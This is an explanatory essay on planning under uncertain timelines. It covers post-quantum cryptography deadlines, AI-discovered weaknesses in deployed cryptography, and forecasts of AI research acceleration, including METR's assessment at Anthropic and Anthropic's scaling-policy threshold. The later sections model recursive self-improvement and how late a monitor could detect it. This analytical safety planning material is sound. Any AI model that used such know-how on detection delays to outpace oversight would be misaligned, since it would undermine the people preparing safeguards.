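Until 2025, a common estimate was that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 20 million physical superconducting qubits. Craig Gidney of Google then showed that better software could do it with fewer than one million. In a deliberately rough calculation, Cloudflare's 2025 post assumes that Google's qubit count doubles every 18 months, which would bring it to one million in 2045 and 20 million in 2052. In this calculation, Gidney's result brings the date forward by seven years without any change in the hardware.

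Two results in spring 2026 concerned the resources a quantum computer would need to break 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used on the internet. Valsorda reports that Google greatly reduced its estimate, to the point where a fast quantum computer could break a key in minutes. The company Oratomic then estimated in a paper that as few as 10,000 physical qubits could be enough, on a slower type of machine in which distant qubits can interact directly.

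Google set a 2029 target for its own migration in *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*, citing progress in hardware and error correction as well as the lower estimates. In April, Cloudflare moved its own target to 2029.

Governments have mostly kept 2035 as the final date and set earlier ones for their most important systems. Canada's 2025 roadmap gives federal departments until the end of 2031 to migrate high-priority systems. Under the European Union's 2025 roadmap, member states should finish migrating high-risk uses by the end of 2030. A US executive order of June 2026 requires federal agencies to switch their most sensitive systems to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures a year later. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the remaining federal systems have until 2035.

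| Who | Most urgent systems | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | End of 2031 | End of 2035 |
| European Union | End of 2030 | End of 2035, where feasible |
| Britain | Start of 2031 | 2035 |
| United States | End of 2030 (encryption), end of 2031 (signatures) | 2035 |
| Google, Cloudflare | 2029 | 2029 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Before the rest | First half of 2027 |

On the survey's averages, a system that switches only at the end of 2035 has a 28–49% chance of facing a CRQC before then. A government could reasonably accept that risk for systems that hold little of value. The 2030 date for encryption is less cautious than it looks, because a message sent just before it that must stay secret for eight years needs protection until the end of 2038. Interpolating between the survey's ten-year and fifteen-year answers gives that message a roughly 42–62% chance of being exposed.

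The two 2029 targets changed what engineers thought they had time to do. Valsorda had drafted an article advising them to replace encryption immediately but take several years to adapt protocols to larger signatures. That advice suited a 2035 deadline, and Valsorda withdrew the advice once 2029 seemed plausible.

Waiting to migrate until a quantum computer can beat an ordinary computer at factoring would leave too little time. According to Cloudflare's 2025 post, even conservative estimates put a CRQC less than three years after that point, so a seven-year migration that began then would finish more than four years late. The largest number that a quantum computer has factored without shortcuts is 15, but that is not a reason to ignore the threat.

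### Can a non-expert say "less than 1%"?

Valsorda's main argument for hurrying, which doesn't depend on an exact forecast, is that decision-makers should ask whether they are sure a CRQC will not exist in 2030. They often ask instead whether one definitely will, and relax when nobody can say so. Several respected specialists now say that one might, and a non-specialist has no good grounds for putting the chance below 1%. Valsorda considers even a small chance unacceptable for people responsible for other people's security.

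Cryptographers are used to much stricter limits. Valsorda mentions a reviewer who rejected a design because an attacker would have had a 1-in-537-million chance of success with enormous effort. The usual limit is about one in four billion.

In the 2024 survey, 18 of the 32 experts said less than 1% for the next five years, but a non-expert could adopt that figure only by largely discounting the other 14. The average of all 32 answers was at least 5%, so those 14 must have averaged at least 11%. To get a combined figure below 1%, the non-expert would have to give them less than a tenth of the total weight, when equal weighting gives them 44%. It is hard to see how someone outside the field could justify that, especially since all 32 answered before the lower qubit estimates of 2025 and 2026.

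A better objection is that the specialists who speak in public are not a random sample. Google, whose staff Valsorda cites, builds quantum computers and may benefit if people think the machines are close. This justifies discounting the 2029 date somewhat, but probably not enough to lower the probability below 1%.

Valsorda's argument gives a minimum probability of 1%. Under the cost-loss rule, that is enough to justify acting if the loss is more than 100 times the cost of protection, as it easily is for a web browser with hundreds of millions of users. The invented bank has a 4% threshold, so it would have to rely on the survey or some other estimate.

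### The risks of switching too fast

Planners can't entirely rule out a serious flaw in a hurried migration, even if they are hurrying because a CRQC might arrive by 2030. In *Bitcoin quantum proof by 2029?*, Batycka reports that Dan Boneh, a cryptographer at Stanford, thinks Bitcoin should prepare now, but that a rushed switch could cause worse failures than the quantum threat itself. Nobody can reverse a theft of bitcoins, so a fault in the new signatures could do permanent damage.

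In the invented example, shortening a project from six years to four reduces the chance of being late from 29% to 17%. If a serious fault would do as much harm as being late, the faster schedule is worthwhile only if haste adds less than 12 percentage points to the chance of a fault. If engineers could repair the fault, so that it did only a fifth as much harm, haste would have to add 60 points to cancel the benefit. Boneh's warning therefore matters most where faults are hard to repair.

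Valsorda expects few faults in ML-KEM and ML-DSA themselves, because they are easier to program safely than the systems they replace. The changes around them may be riskier, since engineers have to fit large signatures into protocols built for small ones.

New algorithms can also turn out to be weak. HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard, has signatures less than a quarter the size of ML-DSA's. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakened HAWK. An organisation that had adopted HAWK early to save space might have had to migrate twice. Cloudflare advises using ML-DSA now because the better candidates will not be ready in time.

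A hybrid can reduce this risk by combining an old algorithm with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. If the old one has a 10% chance of failing by some date, the new one has a 2% chance, and the failures are independent, the hybrid has a 0.2% chance.

Hybrid encryption is already common, but experts disagree about hybrid signatures. Valsorda argued in April that they would waste scarce time, partly because a draft standard defined 18 combinations that engineers would have to support. thezvi reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of independent cryptographers, encouraged hybrids in November.

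The panel was responding to four Anthropic papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. One paper describes a quantum attack that works in theory on keys far larger than anyone uses. Anthropic said the attack had no practical consequences but lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice both standards rely on. The panel advised organisations to continue migrating, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far less effort.

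ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* quotes a member of the panel, IBM's Vadim Lyubashevsky, who estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not break the weakest versions of the two standards. He also warns that premature changes could do more harm than good. Boneh's concern is compatible with an early start, which gives an organisation more time to test.

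### December 2026: weaknesses in the encryption already in use

On 2 December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their migration immediately.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the next day by urging organisations to keep to its existing timetable. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. Whitehouse said there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, but he declined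 to identify the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have moved their migration from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner.

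Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA and the larger curve P-384 might do as a stopgap. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, understands that attacks using ordinary computers have advanced substantially. It assumes that well-resourced governments could now break at least one widely used system, but the companies have not told it the details.

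Browser makers have begun to act on similar suspicions. Google says in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use P-256, a common 256-bit curve. As of 6 December, officials had still not named the affected algorithms. *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) quotes the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who sees no sign that the browser makers believe anyone can break P-256 in practice today.

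OpenAI and Anthropic know what the weaknesses are and decided that several years was too long for their own systems. For planners without access to the findings, that decision is stronger evidence of urgency than the wording of the public warnings. It doesn't mean every organisation should adopt the same date, because AI companies are especially attractive targets for foreign intelligence services.

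The British agency also knows of the discovery and kept its dates of 2031 and 2035. In CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, Whitehouse explains that the discovery was broadly among the scenarios the agency had already considered, and adds that organisations able to move faster should do so.

### A forecast of quantum computers is not a forecast of broken encryption

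The quantum survey covers only when a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048. A bank needs to know when an attacker will be able to read its messages or forge its signatures, which could also happen through a better attack that runs on an ordinary computer. Even perfectly calibrated survey answers would not account for that possibility.

Suppose the invented expert's curve describes a CRQC, and there is also a 2% chance each year of a mathematical discovery that breaks the same encryption without one. If the two are independent, the chance that the encryption is still safe is the product of the chances that neither has happened:

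F_broken(t) = 1 − (1 − F_CRQC(t)) × (1 − F_maths(t))

By year 3, the chance of a CRQC is 10% and the chance of a discovery is 5.9%, so the chance of broken encryption is about 15% if the two are independent. Including the chance of a discovery moves the 10th percentile date from year 3 to year 2.3, and the median from year 10.2 to about year 8.1. If the same advances in AI drive both routes, they are more likely to arrive together, and the chance of broken encryption by year 3 could be from 10% to 15%.

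The 2% is a guess, and before December 2026 many planners would have set it close to zero for well-studied systems. Leaving the second route out of the forecast is the same as giving it a probability of exactly zero.

A usable definition of a CRQC also has to name the algorithm and the attacker, because otherwise organizations that face different attackers would share one arrival date. If Valsorda's inference is right, a few governments may already be able to break P-256 but not RSA-2048, and criminals may be unable to break either for years. A foreign ministry that uses P-256 should then plan as if the technology may already have arrived, while a shop that uses it could treat arrival as a future event with its own distribution.

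The discovery date and the announcement date differ here too. The companies found the weaknesses "in recent months", and other people might have found them earlier and kept quiet. A planner who waits for an official statement that P-256 is broken is forecasting the date of the statement, which could come after someone has already broken it.

Post-quantum migration protects against both routes because the new standards rely on different mathematics. The case for migrating is therefore stronger than one based only on a forecast of quantum computers. Switching from P-256 to P-384 is cheaper and may help against the new discovery, but a CRQC could break either curve. Hybrid encryption in browsers usually pairs ML-KEM with X25519, another of the curves that Valsorda suspects, so X25519 may now add little protection.

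A planner can't list every way an algorithm might fail, so it also helps to be able to replace one quickly, which engineers call crypto-agility. For example, *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) reports that about one in four unexpired web certificates depends on a key that Chrome will reject in March 2027, but nearly all of them will expire before then anyway. Most website owners will get a suitable replacement at a routine renewal, within about three and a half months of the announcement.

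Faster replacement protects signatures much more than stored messages. If the invented expert's curve gives the chance that encryption will be broken by each date, and the organisation starts today, cutting the migration from seven years to six months reduces the chance that signatures are broken before they are replaced from 35% to less than 0.1%. For the last messages sent under the old encryption that must stay secret for eight years, the chance of exposure falls only from 64% to 43%.

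## Case: forecasting an AI research speedup and acting on it

Companies that build AI are watching for a change in the pace of their own progress, which is harder to define than a code-breaking machine, whose effects a bank can roughly predict. AI systems already help to build their successors, so the time between one system and the next may shrink. If progress speeds up, every later AI milestone will arrive earlier, and a company may have only months to install a safety measure that takes a year.

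### Faster than what?

A speedup compares two rates of progress, so a forecaster has to specify the earlier period and the measure of progress. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from Epoch AI, gives two figures for an acceleration in 2024. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR's measure, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, showed an acceleration of only 40%, starting that October. The size of the speedup depends on the measure, so neither figure is the "real" one. An index also has no natural unit, so spacing its points differently would change the ratio.

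The earlier period chosen for comparison matters just as much. If a company's pace doubled in 2024 and again in 2026, its managers could truthfully call the current pace twice that of 2025 or four times that of 2023.

A company's staff may also work many times faster while its AI improves only somewhat faster. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to the Spanish-language news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026). Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains how such a high estimate could be consistent with overall progress only doubling in speed.

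AI progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If both contributed equally to the old pace, and computing power keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If software contributed two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, quadrupling labour alone only doubles the rate of software progress. Speeding up progress by a factor of 2 to 3 therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times as much labour.

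That is close to the employees' 12, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought. Redwood Research makes a similar complaint about an earlier survey on Anthropic's Mythos model in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It thinks the answers mostly recorded impressions and did not follow any particular definition of a speedup. A planner should not put such a number into a timeline without a calculation like Cotra's, and even then the result depends heavily on the calculation's assumptions.

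### A pilot forecast of threefold progress

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 superforecasters, how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast. They measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power and software. Its growth between two AI systems is how many times more computing power developers would have needed to match the later system with the earlier algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. If the later system used twice the computing power, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold.

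The question was whether some two-year period before 2029 would bring as large a relative increase in effective compute as the six years from 2018 through 2023. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought a sharp acceleration was most likely in post-training, the work of improving a model after its initial training, and unlikely in the growth of physical computing power.

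This event is narrower than "progress triples before 2029". The last two-year period that could count starts in January 2027. If progress runs at twice the old pace throughout 2027, it must run at four times the old pace throughout 2028 to qualify. If it stays at the old pace until the middle of 2028, it must run at nine times that pace for the remaining six months. A planner who worries about a tripled pace at any moment before 2029 should therefore use a higher probability than the pilot's.

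METR and the institute also asked forecasters how their probabilities would change if certain events happened first. If AI outperformed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting about a month, the medians would be 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. For a superforecaster who gave both 8% and 18%, such a result would be a useful warning sign. These answers imply that the forecaster put the chance of that result at no more than 44%, since 18% of any higher chance would exceed the overall 8%.

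The experts' median hardly moved. They may have expected AI to manage month-long projects anyway, or thought other obstacles mattered more. Neither group would have learned much if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many participants already expected that by 2027. But if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical.

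The two groups disagreed far more about what an acceleration would do. METR asked about events such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Most of this gap would remain even if progress became ten times as fast. The experts generally thought that threefold progress implied AGI, but many superforecasters did not. Two planners could therefore agree on the chance of a speedup and still disagree about whether it justifies any preparation.

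The medians are rough because there were only 18 participants. Some answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and participants' written explanations suggested that they did not all understand the definitions the same way. The definition is also hard to apply. To decide whether two very different systems perform equally well, METR and the institute imagined a panel of experts judging the systems' economic value. The forecasts also predate 2026.

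### Turning a speedup into a date

Suppose a technology needs ten more years of work at today's pace, and a forecaster thinks the pace will change immediately to one of three levels.

| Pace compared with today | Probability | Years until the technology arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 50% | 10 |
| 2 | 30% | 5 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.5 |

The average multiplier is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4, or 1.9. Dividing ten years by 1.9 gives 5.3 years, but averaging the dates themselves gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 2.5, or 7 years. The first method gives an earlier date because it ignores that each further increase in pace saves less time. Going from 1 to 2 saves five years, while going from 2 to 4 saves only two and a half.

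If a planner wants an average, the average date is the correct one of the two. But neither number shows the 20% chance that the technology arrives in 2.5 years. A planner who needs three years to prepare and will accept at most a 10% risk of being unprepared is already late. The planner can see this only by converting each multiplier into a date before combining the dates.

The forecaster must also say when the speedup starts and whether it lasts. If a technology needs ten years of work at today's pace and the pace quadruples after two years, the technology arrives after four years, rather than the 2.5 it would take if the pace quadrupled immediately. If the pace instead starts at twice today's and doubles every year, the work takes about 2.2 years, compared with five if the pace stays at twice today's.

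### A feedback loop with no fixed date

The pace may keep rising because better AI does more research, which produces better AI. Whether it keeps rising depends on how much research speeds up with extra labour and how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If the first effect outweighs the second, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, examine this loop with figures from a Cambridge working paper. They assume that AI does all the research, that the first doubling takes 4.5 months on average, and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The average waits are then 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 months and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into about 19 months, which mathematicians call an explosion. The working paper treats infinite progress as a sign that the model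 has broken down, not as a prediction, but the 19-month figure gives a rough idea of how long people would have to react.

Fitting a smooth curve to such a process gives one date, which can look far more certain than it is. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to one to two thousand years of population figures and calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues instead model improvements as arriving at random. In their model, each improvement multiplies capability by the same factor and raises the hazard rate for the next one. Their results depend greatly on how large the improvements are.

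| Gain from each improvement | Average time to explosion | Middle 90% of outcomes | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | Almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20% |

All four rows start from the same average growth rate. When progress consists of hundreds of small steps, good and bad luck cancel out. When it consists of a few large steps, one long wait can delay the explosion, and a lucky start can bring it much closer. Lumpy progress therefore makes the average date later, but it also raises the risk that a planner who needs twelve months won't have them, from almost zero to 20%.

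In this model, the relative uncertainty about the time left doesn't shrink as the explosion approaches. If each improvement is a doubling, the time left averages 4.2 times the current average doubling time, and its spread stays proportional to that average. To have a 95% chance of finishing a twelve-month response in time, a company has to start while the average doubling time is at least 5.6 months. At the example's starting value of 4.5 months, the chance of not finishing in time is already 14%. A company could therefore tie its preparations to the measured doubling time instead of a calendar date, although it would also have to know the model's other parameters.

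Uncertainty about the strength of the feedback changes the late tail more than luck does. The working paper cites a 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09 for this strength, where anything above 1 leads to an explosion. Li and colleagues fit a lognormal distribution to that interval and treat progress as smooth. This gives a 26% chance that no explosion ever happens. If one does, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten.

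The tail is long because a feedback strength barely above 1 still leads to an explosion, but only after a very long wait. Far enough into the future, doubling the wait only halves the chance that an eventual explosion is still to come. The average wait is therefore infinite even if the forecaster excludes the cases where the explosion never happens, so the conditional mean, which usually avoids the problem of "never", fails here too.

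Percentile dates still work when the distribution includes a 26% chance of "never". With these inputs, the 10th percentile is about 7 months after AI takes over the research, and the median is about 27 months after. The chance is 63% within five years and 69% within ten. A planner would treat this as urgent, though someone who looked only at the late tail could see grounds for patience.

These are illustrations, not forecasts, as Li and colleagues say. Nobody has measured the typical size of an improvement, and the model leaves out shortages of computing power and data. It also assumes that each improvement helps with research immediately. If AI systems contribute only after a fixed delay for training and deployment, progress can't become infinite in a finite time. Growth could still be very fast, though. With a three-month delay, the total number of doublings so far would eventually double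 about every six months.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about a real speedup comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

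METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch AI index, on which scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, whose results a program or another model can grade.

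If the pace stayed constant, work that would have taken ten years at the old pace would take very different lengths of time across METR's estimates.

| Estimate | Speedup | Time for ten years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 5.3 years |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 | 3.6–6.7 years |
| METR's broader judgement | 1.3–3 | 3.3–7.7 years |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1–2.9 | 3.4–9.1 years |
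| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 7.1 years |

The confidence interval is narrower than the other two ranges because it leaves out uncertainty about how to do the analysis, such as which models to include. An earlier estimate in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model was 1.7, and adding newer, unreleased models raised it to 1.9. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace.

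Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current speedup, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. AI could not yet, on its own, make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

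A recent entry on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running thread, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason at length. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from this training later. Nobody credited AI research assistants for OpenAI's acceleration, because the assistants of 2024 were not good enough.

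According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR answers that a research breakthrough might have started the speedup but can't explain why it has lasted. Nostalgebraist's finding that OpenAI's faster pace also lasted weakens this argument. The dispute matters for planning because a one-off gain from a new training method would leave Anthropic at a steady doubled pace, while a gain from AI doing research could grow with every new model.

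METR may have had better reasons, but readers can't check them because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining exactly what drove the speedup would be commercially harmful and would show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

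A planner outside the company has to decide how far to trust METR's judgement. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on them, and McCandlish said that many of its conclusions matched his own. According to thezvi, METR's staff had also not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so they were probably not trying to confirm a fear. These are reasons to take a speedup near 2 seriously. The 80% share deserves less weight, because METR called it a guess and little of the published evidence bears on it.

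### A rule that counts expectations

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable, includes a rule for a speedup in AI research. In Cotra's summary, the rule applies when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating the work, rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Rodriguez explains that by the time Anthropic reaches this threshold, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

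The second condition could decide the case by itself. If AI caused 80% of a speedup from 1 to 1.9, AI's contribution alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. A strict reader could say AI had not doubled the pace, while a looser reader would need only a doubled total and a plausible claim that AI was the main cause.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup factor just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2.

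METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If 1.97 were the median, with uncertainty about as wide as METR's later confidence interval, the chance that the true speedup exceeded 2 would be over 45%. Anthropic had reason to put that chance lower, since it suspected its central estimate was too high. Even so, readers of the public version could not have known that the estimate was so close to 2.

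In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's overall conclusion that the public report "understates" the acceleration.

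In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and METR thought it gave little evidence about the overall risk.

Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

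Because expectations also count towards the rule's threshold, Anthropic could act without first settling whether the true speedup was 1.9 or 2.1, which METR's data could not have shown. The wording also left open whether the July models had already crossed the threshold. METR had criticised the August report on this point.

### What probability should "expected" mean?

In the earlier example, the pace has a 50% chance of staying the same, a 30% chance of doubling and a 20% chance of quadrupling. A company with this forecast could reasonably say that it does or does not "expect" progress to double, depending on what it means by the word. If it means the average outcome, it does not expect a doubling, because the average multiplier is 1.9. If it means an outcome that is more likely than not, it still does not, because the chance that the pace at least doubles is exactly 50%. If it means an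 outcome with at least a 10% chance, it does.

The forecast also lacks a time period. Someone who is sure that AI will double the pace of research one day can say they "expect" it now, and could have said so ten years ago. The natural period is the time it takes to put precautions in place. If better security takes a year to install and has to work when the pace doubles, the decision depends on the chance of a doubling within the next year.

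Waiting for an observed doubling would leave too little time to act. Li and colleagues calculate how soon a monitor could distinguish a self-accelerating process from steady growth with a 5% chance of error. Their assumptions favor the monitor, which knows the original pace and how fast an acceleration would be. If each improvement adds 1%, the monitor can tell the difference after 6.6 months on average, about 10 months before the explosion. If each improvement is a doubling, the monitor needs about 17 months, and less than two months remain. In either case, a one-year security project started then would probably finish too late.

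If a company loses nine times as much from a year without adequate security as from a year of unnecessary security, the percentile formula for readiness dates implies that it should act when the probability of a doubling reaches 10%, rather than wait until that probability passes 50%.

The two rules can take effect many months apart. Suppose a company's central forecast for its speedup a year ahead is rising by 0.05 each month, and the forecast has a log standard deviation of 0.25. The chance of exceeding 2 reaches 10% when the central forecast is 1.45, and 50% when it is 2. The first rule therefore takes effect eleven months before the second, which is nearly the whole lead time of the security project.

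Recent forecasts suggest that the uncertainty should not be much narrower than that. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, which was much too low if 1.9 is right.

A 10% rule would produce more false alarms, and its result would depend on whom the company asked. In the 2025 pilot, experts gave a threefold acceleration a median probability of 20%, which would have met the threshold, but superforecasters gave it 8%. A company that preferred to delay could choose the more sceptical group.

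A company can reduce both problems by linking different precautions to different probabilities. It could start cheap or slow precautions, such as planning better security and recruiting the people to run it, when the probability of a speedup reaches 10%. It could delay expensive ones that it can apply within days, such as pausing some internal use of a model, until the probability is much higher. For each step, it would publish the period, the measure of progress, the baseline and its estimated probability, so that outsiders could later score the forecasts.

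It can also turn the probability into a condition an auditor can check, as with capability thresholds. With the invented numbers above, the company would start its security project when its central forecast reached 1.45. Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, put the current speedup at 1.5 or more. A forecast for the following year would presumably have been no lower, so this rule would have triggered the project by the time the documentation was published.

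## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

A company with one security system to install can plan around a single percentile date, but a foundation that funds fifty projects has no single deadline and must decide how to divide its money among them. Some projects take so long that they will help only if the technology arrives late, while others will be ready soon but may be out of date in ten years.

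### Probability, leverage and finishing in time

The planner can split the future into periods, multiply three numbers for each period, and add up the results:

value of a project = sum over all periods of p × w × c

Here p is the probability that the technology arrives in that period, w is how much a finished project would matter if it did, and c is the chance that the project is finished by then. People who work on AI risk call w "leverage".

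Suppose two projects cost the same, and the planner uses the invented expert's distribution. The quick project is finished at year 2 and the slow one at year 6, but the slow one does twice as much good. Neither helps if the technology never arrives, or arrives before the project is finished.

If work matters equally whenever the technology arrives, the quick project scores 0.86, the probability that the technology arrives after year 2. The slow project scores 1.21, twice the probability of arrival after year 6, so it is the better choice. Suppose instead that work matters three times as much if the technology arrives within six years, when few other people will have prepared, and a third as much if it arrives after year 20.

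| Arrival | Probability | Leverage | Quick project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 2 | 4% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Years 2–6 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Years 6–20 | 44% | 1 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| After year 20 | 17% | 1/3 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Never | 10% | – | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **1.25** | **0.99** |

With these weights, the quick project is the better choice. The two projects would tie if the early weight were about 2 instead of 3. Nobody can measure leverage, so finding this break-even value is more useful than arguing over whether the weight should be 3 or 3.5.

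The foundation can also fund both projects, since the first million spent on a project usually achieves more than the tenth. If each project's effect grows with the square root of the money it gets, the best split is proportional to the squares of the two scores. The quick project then gets a third of the money when all periods matter equally, and 61% with the weights in the table. A disagreement about leverage therefore changes the split a lot, but both sides should still fund both projects.

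### Ord's case for slow projects

In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord says he thinks governments, universities and civil society should hedge more against early arrival, giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. People who already work on AI risk may have the opposite problem. Ord thinks they already hedge strongly and may even be betting on early arrival, but he isn't sure because it is hard to know everything they are working on.

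The slow projects Ord has in mind include founding a research field, building an organisation, training students and writing a book. Some of these grow for many years. Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities, now has more than 10,000 members. He later hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risks, because he thought AGI might be too close, but he now considers the book one of the best things he has done.

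On Ord's timelines, a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its value, because transformative AI has only a one-in-five chance of arriving first. A person's best option is often several times better than their second best, so a 20% loss may not change which one is better. Ord guesses that when somebody's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

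Late arrival would also change which plans work. By 2035, other companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI policy. Ord therefore advises people who take late arrival seriously to rely less on plans designed for today's politicians and companies.

The 80% figure doesn't include leverage, which Ord treats as a separate factor. If work matters three times as much during the next five years, those years have 0.6 of a total weight of 1.4, and the book keeps only 57% of its value. A change in the forecast can matter even more. The AI Futures Project's November forecast, which came months after Ord's essay, put a less demanding milestone in 2027. Anyone who accepts that forecast has reason to worry that a book begun now will come too late.

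### The case for favouring early arrival

Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that people should generally favour working early and working on risks that might come early. If a risk comes late, more people will probably have worked on it by then, so one more contribution makes less difference. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of total effort, an extra year of work does about ten times as much good when added to 10 years of other people's work as when added to 100.

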